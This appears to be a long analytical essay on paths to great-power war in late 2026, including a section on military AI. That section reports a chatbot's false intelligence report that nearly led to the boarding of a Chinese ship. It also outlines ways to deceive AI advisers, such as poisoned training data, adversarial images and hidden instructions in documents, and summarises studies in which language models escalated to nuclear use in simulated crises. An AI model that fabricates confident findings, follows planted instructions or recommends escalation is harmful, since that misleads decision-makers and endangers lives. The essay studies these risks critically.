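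Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. In mid-June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to lead to a full settlement. The United States lifted the blockade, and delegations met in Switzerland. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz crossings nearly triple, Marine Traffic and Kpler data show* (2026) reported a rapid recovery in shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. It also reported that the two governments were already contradicting each other about nuclear inspections. President Trump said Iran had agreed to them, while Iranian officials said they had no plans to allow them at the damaged sites.

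The truce broke down within weeks, and fighting resumed on 8 July. On 11 July, Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that Trump had declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue. The United States reimposed the blockade three days later, while Iran vowed to assert its own control of the strait, according to NPR's *Trump scraps his Hormuz shipping charge idea* (2026). Diplomats partly credited a lull in late July to Pakistan, which had stayed in contact with Iran, the United States, Saudi Arabia and China throughout the American bombing (Iqbal, 2026, *Lull in Iran, US fighting 'achieved by fresh round of diplomacy'*).

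The war has since become a contest over shipping. AP's *Iran war* (2026) describes a stalemate that has lasted several months. Since July, American forces have disabled seven ships and turned back 166 others. On 6 December an American aircraft disabled the Fogas, an Angolan-flagged gas tanker, in the Gulf of Oman. No injuries were reported. American commanders said the ship had come from an Iranian port, but *US Bombs Tanker It Claims Was Attempting To 'Violate the Blockade'* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that a tracking service listed its last port as Duqm in Oman, although such records are not always reliable.

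Iran also attacks shipping, but its statements leave it some room to deny responsibility. On 5 December its Revolutionary Guards announced that explosions and fires had struck five tankers. They said the tankers had used unauthorised routes, but not who was responsible for the explosions and fires. On 30 October they had announced similar fires on four tankers, according to Reuters' *Iran's IRGC Navy Says Four Tankers Catch Fire In Strait Of Hormuz* (2026). Twice in the week before 6 December, American forces said they had hit Iranian sea drones that were trying to lay mines.

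Distrust is a major obstacle to a settlement. If Iran admits inspectors and reopens the strait, it gives up most of what it could use to punish a new attack. Israel began the war of June 2025 two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks, so Iranian leaders have reason to doubt that negotiating will protect them. The United States cannot be sure what Iran would do with its nuclear programme once the blockade ended.

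Diplomacy continues at a low level. In a letter at the end of October, Vice-President Vance proposed new ceasefire negotiations that would have to include the nuclear issue. On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate channels to Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE*. The next day Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran was ready for dialogue, and Pakistan again offered to host it.

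The war would become one between great powers only if China or Russia entered it, and neither has. Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, but the treaty does not oblige Russia to fight. China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war, so the blockade is the most likely cause of a clash between American and Chinese forces. An American aircraft could kill the crew of a Chinese-owned tanker. The Chinese navy could also begin escorting ships to and from Iran, and an American commander would then have to either let them through, which would ruin the blockade, or threaten to fire on Chinese warships.

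China has good reasons not to force that choice. Its navy would be fighting far from home for a country China has not promised to defend, and Iran's attacks on tankers also endanger oil that China buys from other Gulf states. American forces have limited the danger by warning ships before firing, and have turned back almost 24 ships for each one they have disabled. The war seems much more likely to spread to more of the Middle East than to draw in China or Russia.

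### Korea

Korea has had an armistice since 1953 but still has no peace treaty. Commanders for the United Nations, North Korea and China signed the armistice, but South Korea did not. The armistice set a land boundary but left the sea boundary in the west unsettled. In March 2010 an explosion sank a South Korean warship near that sea boundary and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, which North Korea denied. That November, North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island.

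Korea is unusual because all three great powers have made written promises there. The United States has a defence treaty with South Korea and keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. China's 1961 treaty with North Korea obliges it to help if someone attacks the North, and Russia made a similar promise in June 2024. If a large war broke out, each would therefore have to decide on the first day whether to get involved. But the promises to the North leave some room for interpretation, especially if North Korea attacked first.

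The crisis in the Council's survey begins with new North Korean nuclear tests, which the experts judged about as likely as not. A test alone would be a weak reason to fight, since North Korea had already tested six bombs by 2017. Another skirmish at sea seems a more direct path to war. South Korea has promised to answer an attack forcefully and has plans to strike North Korea's leaders and missiles in a war. If North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, thought such a strike was coming, he would have to use nuclear weapons quickly or risk losing them.

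The restraints on another full-scale war in Korea have held for more than seventy years. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and the Kim family would be unlikely to survive a war with the United States. China wants neither a war nor American troops on its border. But a patron's refusal would restrain North Korea less now than in 1950, when Kim Il Sung needed Stalin's permission and weapons to invade. Kim Jong Un has a nuclear arsenal and two patrons, China and Russia.

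### The South China Sea and the East China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, although an international tribunal rejected the legal basis for much of that claim in 2016. China's coastguard rams Philippine vessels and fires water cannon at them to drive them away from disputed reefs. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines and says the treaty covers Philippine coastguard ships in these waters. In 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos said the deliberate killing of a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. A ramming that drowned a Philippine crew could therefore start a crisis that involves the United States. The Council's experts considered an armed confrontation there unlikely in 2026. The reefs are worth little, and both coastguards have mostly avoided using guns.

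Japan controls a group of uninhabited islands north-east of Taiwan that China also claims. Japan calls them the Senkakus, and China calls them the Diaoyu. The American defence treaty with Japan covers the islands, and the dispute over them is becoming harder to separate from the one over Taiwan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a threat to Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China responded with economic pressure, and in December Japan accused Chinese fighters of aiming their radar at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa. The Council's experts mentioned the islands only among additional concerns.

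Farley also lists Kashmir as a flashpoint. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was serious, but no great power has promised to fight for either country.

### Sudan and Yemen

Sudan's civil war is among the deadliest in the world for civilians. The Rapid Support Forces captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025 after a siege of more than 500 days, and tens of thousands of civilians died in the massacre there, according to PRIO. Egypt supports the army, which has also used Iranian and Turkish drones. The United Arab Emirates allegedly backs the Rapid Support Forces.

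These backers are regional powers, and several of them are partners of the United States. In September 2025 the United States joined Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in calling for a humanitarian truce. Russia's Wagner fighters had ties to the Rapid Support Forces, but the Russian government later moved closer to the army, from which it wants a naval base on the Red Sea. China has made no military commitment to either side.

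Sudan's civil war adds almost nothing to the present chance of a world war. For it to cause a great-power war, Russia would have to build its base and defend the Sudanese army with its own forces, the United States would have to intervene on the opposite side, and the two would then have to fight over a country in which neither has a vital interest. No evidence suggests that either government is considering the first two steps. The war could still spread to Chad, South Sudan or Ethiopia, and ending it would save a great many lives.

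Yemen's civil war has gone further than Sudan's toward a direct war between great powers, because it helped draw the United States into fighting. Iran armed the Houthis against a government that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates supported. The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, the United States bombed them in 2024 and 2025, and they joined Iran's war in 2026. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also came into conflict in December 2025, when Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment in the port of Mukalla that Saudi officials said had come from the Emirates for southern separatists. But nothing yet brings Chinese or Russian forces into confrontation with American ones in Yemen, so a direct war between great powers is as hypothetical there as in Sudan.

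### How one war affects another

Wars can influence each other without merging, most clearly when they draw on the same scarce weapons. Farley argues that the war with Iran keeps drawing American ships, aircraft and missiles away from a possible fight with China, and that the American position in Asia may be at its most vulnerable in recent history. Trade disputes with Japan and South Korea have also weakened that position politically.

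Ships and aircraft can return to the Pacific within weeks, but missiles take much longer to replace. During the twelve days of fighting in June 2025, American forces fired an estimated 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight. That was about a quarter of the American stock, and the armed forces expected to receive only about a dozen new ones that year. The manufacturer has since agreed to build many more, but expanding production takes years.

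Fearon's model shows how a shortage of American missiles could make a war over Taiwan more likely. Suppose Chinese leaders value the present arrangement, including their hope of peaceful unification, at 0.15 of what Taiwan is worth to them, and expect a war to do them harm equal to 0.3. If their chance of winning is 0.4, war is worth 0.1 (0.4 minus 0.3), and they wait. If the shortage raises their chance to 0.5, war is worth 0.2, and they have a reason to attack before the stocks recover. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the expected harm. If Chinese leaders expect a war to do them more harm than Taiwan is worth, as they might with nuclear weapons involved, no shortage of missiles would make an attack worthwhile.

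History offers mixed evidence on whether China is more likely to attack Taiwan when American forces are occupied elsewhere. American marines landed in Lebanon in July 1958, and in August China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan. Mao presented the shelling partly as support for Arab countries against the United States, though historians think he also wanted a crisis to mobilise people at home. The aircraft carrier Essex, which had supported the landing in Lebanon, had to sail through the Suez Canal to Taiwan. But China did not attack Taiwan while American armies were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, although it was far weaker then. American action against Iran may make China more cautious, because it shows that the United States is willing to use force.

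Alliances also connect the wars. Iran supplied the design for many of the drones Russia fires at Ukraine. North Korea sent Russia shells and, from late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers, who gained experience of modern war that they could use in Korea. Food prices connect the wars more loosely. Werz warns that attacks on Black Sea grain ports and a fertiliser shortage caused by the Iran war will do the most harm to the harvests of 2027 and 2028, in the countries least able to cope. That could worsen civil wars, though mostly in places where great powers have little at stake.

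These connections mean that ending a war can reduce danger elsewhere. Suppose the yearly chance of war over Taiwan were normally 1 per cent, but 1.5 per cent while the United States was diverting missiles to the Gulf. A settlement with Iran would eventually remove the extra half a percentage point, even if China would never have fought for Iran. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be close to zero. It is still a stronger reason to link the Iran war to a great-power war than the possibility of Chinese or Russian troops joining it.

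### The conflicts compared

Nearly all the ways these conflicts could bring great powers into direct war involve the United States fighting either China or Russia, and most of the danger comes from Taiwan and NATO's border with Russia. Korea is quieter, but the great powers' commitments there could make a war spread quickly. The last column is a judgement based on the great powers' commitments in each conflict and how close the forces are to each other.

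| Conflict | State in late 2026 | Great powers committed | Likeliest path to a direct clash | Strength of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No fighting; no peace treaty | China claims it; the United States arms it and may defend it | Chinese ships stop traffic and American ships escort it | Strong |
| Ukraine and NATO's border | Full-scale war in Ukraine | Russia fights; the United States must help defend NATO members | A deadly incident over NATO territory leads to retaliation | Strong |
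| Korea | Armistice | The United States has a treaty with the South; China and Russia have treaties with the North | A skirmish at sea grows and brings in the allies | Moderate |
| South China Sea | Coastguard confrontations | China claims it; the United States has a treaty with the Philippines | A collision kills a Philippine crew | Moderate |
| East China Sea | Armed patrols, no fighting | China claims the islands; the United States has a treaty with Japan | A clash at sea or in the air, probably during a Taiwan crisis | Moderate |
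| Iran | Stalemate and blockade | The United States fights; China and Russia have no duty to | American forces confront Chinese ships | Weak; the indirect effect on Taiwan may matter more |
| Yemen | Civil war linked to the Iran war | The United States has fought the Houthis | Another great power would first have to enter | Very weak |
| Sudan | Civil war | None | Two great powers would first have to enter | Only imagined |

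## What does AI do to decisions in a military crisis?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. They called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident on 18 September. It is the clearest public example of an AI error pushing two great powers towards a clash, although everything known about it comes from anonymous sources.

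### The Chinese ship

According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public sources and intercepted communications from classified databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the American military.

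Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that the analyst had used a chatbot, and found that it had misidentified the cargo.

Two of Lillis and Cohen's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

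CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed a threat. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though a former senior official told CNN that the two may not differ much.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to turn violent, China to retaliate against American forces, and the fighting to grow into a nuclear war. China and the United States have got through worse incidents without fighting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners chose the wrong building, killing three Chinese journalists. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

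American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when officials believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. The two governments quarreled bitterly but never came near war.

A boarding in 2026 would therefore probably have caused a diplomatic crisis rather than a war, but it would have been more dangerous than the Yinhe affair because China's armed forces are much stronger now and the Americans were already fighting in the region. A clash with Chinese ships is the most likely way for the Iran war to become a war between great powers, and the report nearly caused such a clash even though China had not decided to challenge the United States.

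### Military AI in Ukraine and Iran

The analyst was using AI for work that armed forces now routinely give it. In Ukraine, both sides have drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight after an operator has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. Other software searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages for possible targets.

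In the Iran war, American forces used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In late February a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that staff had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that military computer systems had not shared information. These were failures of people and record-keeping, and better software might have caught the note. But software that suggests targets faster leaves staff less time to check each one, unless commanders add staff or accept fewer targets.

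In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that AI-assisted intelligence made possible missions that special forces could not have carried out years ago. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that he also warned of hostile groups using simple AI tools to undermine leaders' confidence in digital information.

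Private companies can now track armed forces too. Chinese firms used AI to analyse American troop and equipment movements during the Iran war and published the results, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). One firm, Jing'an, claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 movements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials doubt such firms can break into the communications of stealth aircraft. Still, this tracking makes a clash even harder to keep secret.

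### Convincing reports and false alarms

Analysts' writing usually shows when they are unsure, but language models often write just as confidently from bad evidence as from good, so readers can no longer treat a polished report as a sign of careful work. The analyst's decision to have AI format the report may have mattered as much as the original error. The claim about the cargo might have looked like a guess in a chat window, but ynet points out that commanders are used to treating documents in the standard format as reliable.

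Even accurate software produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a program screens 10,000 cargoes, one of which contains weapons parts. It correctly flags that one but also flags one in every thousand harmless cargoes. Officials receive about 11 alerts, all but one of them false.

A second check helps a great deal. If it confirms the real case but only 5 per cent of the false ones, about two-thirds of the remaining alerts will be correct. But the check has to be independent. If an official asks the same chatbot to confirm its answer, or asks another analyst who has read only the finished report, the reply may repeat the original mistake.

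People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The opposite mistake, disregarding a machine that is right, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the computer on the American cruiser Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them. The ship shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

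For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or a computer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This excessive trust levelled off among people with the most knowledge. If soldiers respond the same way, a short training course could make them more likely to follow bad advice from AI.

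### Less time to decide

Military crews make fatal mistakes under time pressure even without AI. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the cruiser's group noticed that a contact the ship was treating as an enemy missile carried friendly markings, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. That information reached the cruiser too late. Software that connected the group's data faster might have prevented the mistake, but speeding up only the decision to fire could have made it worse.

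Nuclear warning systems give leaders only minutes to decide how to respond. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov used knowledge of American strategy that the warning system did not use. A modern AI system might use such knowledge, but it might also give a wrong answer too quickly and persuasively for an officer to question it.

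Faster analysis could leave more time for thought. If software reduces four hours of analysis to one, a president gains three hours to decide, unless the rival uses similar software to attack three hours sooner. Each government may want both sides to slow down but still fear being the slower one. Faster software could also increase the advantage of striking first, which, by Fearon's reasoning, would make a settlement harder to reach.

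### When autonomous weapons meet

Autonomous weapons could start a fight that neither government ordered. For example, a Chinese patrol boat with no crew might be programmed to fire on anything that jams its sensors, and an American drone to jam any boat that comes within a kilometre. If they met, the drone would jam the boat and the boat would fire. Other machines nearby might then join in under their own rules. In *Army of None* (2018), the former American soldier Paul Scharre compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. A five-second trading halt in one important market helped stop the fall, but nobody can impose such a halt on two hostile armed forces.

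*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia. The American and Chinese sides both had many autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, and its human players had to imagine how the machines would behave, so it identifies a possible danger but does not show how likely it is.

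The loss of a machine is also easier to ignore than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a strike and then cancelled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Because such losses are easier to ignore, each fight between machines is less likely to start a war, but these fights may become more common. In Ukraine people still choose most of the targets, so there is very little experience of autonomous weapons fighting each other.

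### Catalytic war

A third party could also try to start a war between two countries by making one believe that the other had attacked it or was about to. Strategists began calling this "catalytic war" around 1960, when they feared that a small nuclear power might fire a missile and leave the superpowers to blame each other. James Johnson, in *'Catalytic Nuclear War' in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2021), argued that AI makes this kind of deception possible for more states, and even for terrorist groups.

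An attacker could fool people with a fake recording, such as a general's voice ordering an attack, or fool the software that advises them. They could plant false examples in a warning system's training data, or alter an object slightly so that an image-recognition program mistakes it for something else. Language models may also follow instructions hidden in a document they are processing. Nobody has reported that an outsider deceived the chatbot in the ship incident, but a government that wanted to damage relations between China and the United States could plant false shipping records for such a system to find.

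On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then phoned the real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, who denied making the call. AI that imitates voices would make such a call more convincing today, but calling the real minister back would still expose it.

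To succeed, a deception has to convince one government, make it blame the intended country, lead it to act before it checks, and provoke serious retaliation. If each of these had a one-in-five chance, a single attempt would succeed about once in 625 times. AI might matter most by making it easier to try many times. A hundred independent attempts would have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because governments would become more suspicious after the first few. That suspicion would also be dangerous if it stopped leaders from believing true warnings or sincere offers of peace.

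### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers by placing them in imaginary crises. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in a few cases to the use of nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback escalated most severely. The models tested are now several generations old.

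In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. When a model chose a nuclear threat or attack, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with a more extreme one. Only the side that had made the move was told that this was an accident.

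At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, usually against military targets. All-out nuclear attacks were rarer, with three in total. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In 268 cases where one side made a nuclear move, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

No model used any of the eight options for concessions, which began with a symbolic gesture of restraint. But the models chose to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their decisions. Most governments would call that a withdrawal, so Payne's conclusion that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal is slightly too strong.

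GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all eight of those games and won six. In the six games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in only one and lost every game against other models. Payne suspects that training made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and an attempt to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

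### How often models recommend nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models with questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

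Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences to the question that described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

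The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know whether the model would give different advice if asked again.

### What makes a model favour intervention

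In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model, whether it would order a military intervention. The experiment varied seven facts in each of five scenarios, which gave 640 versions. The model answered each version 100 times with a score from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely invade").

| Change in the scenario | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| High domestic support for war, instead of low | +25.6 |
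| High chance of a quick victory, instead of low | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation, instead of limited | −8.9 |
| High deaths among the country's own troops, instead of low | −7.6 |
| Severe economic damage, instead of modest | −6.5 |
| High civilian deaths in the other country, instead of low | −5.7 |
| An opportunity that is about to close, instead of a stable one | +1.1 |

The average score was 35. It was highest, at 43, when the model had to decide whether to defend a self-governing island against a neighbouring great power, a situation much like Taiwan's. It was lowest, at 30, when the model led a country considering invading such an island.

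The results were only partly consistent across models, though Chupilkin describes them as remarkably consistent. In a scenario based on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, GPT-4o had an average score of 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 one of 39. A closing opportunity barely affected most models' scores but raised Sonnet's by 19 points. This tendency is worrying in an adviser because the usual argument for a preventive war is that an opportunity is about to close.

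### Can better instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried changes an ordinary user could make. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are, reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

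Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed. A user can reduce it with one sentence, but could probably increase it the same way. The results also come from one model and ten runs of each version, and escalation still increased during the simulated fortnight. The scores did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave away everything would have scored well.

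### What the simulations can tell us

The rules of Payne's games rewarded force. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two actions was larger. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The rules treated an all-out nuclear attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn.

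Unlike the governments in Fearon's model, Payne's players had little to gain from a settlement. They lost troops and weapons, but the game did not score dead citizens or ruined cities, and one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. A concession therefore brought a player closer to defeat and gave it nothing in return. The instructions also discouraged concessions. Players read in one scenario that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another that backing down would look like weakness. The game's design may therefore explain the absence of concessions as much as the models' own tendencies do.

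Small risks add up during a long crisis, so the benchmark is less reassuring than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in every turn, at least one would do so in almost half of such games. Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, about twice that share, and differences in the rules and scenarios could plausibly explain the gap.

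Neither study included human players for comparison. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 200 national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, in a game with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly found that players in American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a large American exercise in 1983, ended in an imaginary nuclear war.

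Payne's portraits of individual models, such as Claude as a "calculating hawk", are especially uncertain because most combinations of players and scenario occurred only once, and the benchmark shows that answers can change a lot between identical runs. Newer models have also replaced the ones in all these studies. The most useful finding for future models is that restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another, so armed forces should test the exact system they plan to use, with realistic deadlines and bad news.

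The models' choices in Payne's games also took effect at once, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. A human adviser or commander can reject a bad suggestion, but human control over the final order gives limited protection if the people in charge have false information. In the ship incident, the chatbot had no authority and people made every decision, yet aircraft reportedly took off.

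### Could AI calm a crisis?

The best argument for using AI in a crisis is that it could help governments judge each other more accurately, since they often go to war because they misjudge each other. In the earlier example, government A had to choose between a safe demand for 0.65 of some land and a demand for 0.75 that government B might fight over. If war is worth 0.5 to A, the larger demand is the better choice when A thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to accept it. Software that predicted exactly what B would accept would remove the risk of war. But suppose the true chance is 50 per cent and the software estimates it at 80 per cent. A then makes the larger demand and runs a 50 per cent risk of war, when a correct estimate would have led it to make the safe demand.

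AI may already help to warn of attacks. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of the system's reliability without a record of the company's false alarms. American intelligence agencies also warned of the invasion, and Russia attacked anyway. Early warning gives a threatened country time to prepare, but it prevents a war only if the attacker depended on surprise or if the extra time allows a deal.

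Checking reports is a more modest use of AI and probably a safer one. A second program could have examined the ship's original documents without seeing the analyst's conclusion, or linked each sentence of the report to the evidence behind it. If the claim about nuclear components had no source, a reader could have noticed before anyone planned a boarding. Labelling the report as a chatbot's work would also have helped, because officials found the error once they looked more closely at how the analyst had produced the report.

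AI can also suggest options that leaders have overlooked. In October 1962, President Kennedy and many of his advisers first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument. A language model could list alternatives within minutes and explain how each might look from Moscow. The improvement Elbaum and Panter achieved by asking for ideas about de-escalation suggests this could work.

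But pointing out a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened the other side's cities in the same turn. Human leaders can also ignore good advice, or ask only for arguments that support what they already want to do. An AI tool could calm a crisis only if its users asked for reasons to wait and had time to consider them.

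## Could competition over AI turn an old dispute into a great-power war?

Competition over AI could lead to war even without a software failure or a misread intelligence report. A government that expected a rival to become far stronger through AI might choose to fight while it still had a good chance of winning. An old dispute could then determine where the war began and how each side justified it.

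### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon's bargaining model can show this temptation once it has two periods instead of one. Powell (2006) worked out the general argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*, but a simple version is enough here.

Suppose A and B divide a stake worth 1 in this decade and again in the next. If they fight now, the winner keeps the whole stake in both decades. A would win a war now with probability *p*1 and a war next decade with probability *p*2. Either war would do A damage worth *a*.

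Fighting now is worth 2*p*1 − *a* to A. To prevent a war, B can offer A at most the whole of the present stake, worth 1. In the next decade B will be stronger and will leave A only what A could get by fighting then, which is *p*2 − *a*. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*2 − *a*, and A attacks if

2*p*1 − *p*2 > 1

The damage cancels out because A loses that amount either way, through a war now or through a worse deal later. If *p*1 is 0.7 and *p*2 is 0.3, the left side is 1.1 and A attacks. If *p*2 is 0.5, the left side is 0.9 and A accepts peace. B would promise A a better deal in the next decade to prevent the war, but A has no reason to believe it.

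The example assumes that A cares about the next decade as much as this one, that B makes the final offer, and that nothing A offers will persuade B to stop growing stronger. It also assumes that *a* is smaller than *p*2, since otherwise A would later give up the stake instead of fighting for it.

Whether A attacks depends heavily on who makes the final offer. In Powell's own model the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps more after its decline and has less reason to attack. If the two-period example is changed to match, A attacks only if 2*p*1 − *p*2 is greater than 1 plus both sides' costs. If those costs were 0.2 and 0.15, a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 would no longer cause a war, but a fall from 0.7 to zero still would.

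Powell also considers states that bargain indefinitely and care a great deal about the future. If a war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, the declining side attacks only when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no decline is large enough to justify an attack. This is a strong reason to doubt that two nuclear powers would fight a preventive war, unless one of them thought it could escape most of the destruction.

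### A rival close to superintelligence

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the fear that the United States could use powerful AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way on every important matter indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that any AI could provide such an advantage, but they think governments that feared for their country's survival might still risk a nuclear war to prevent it.

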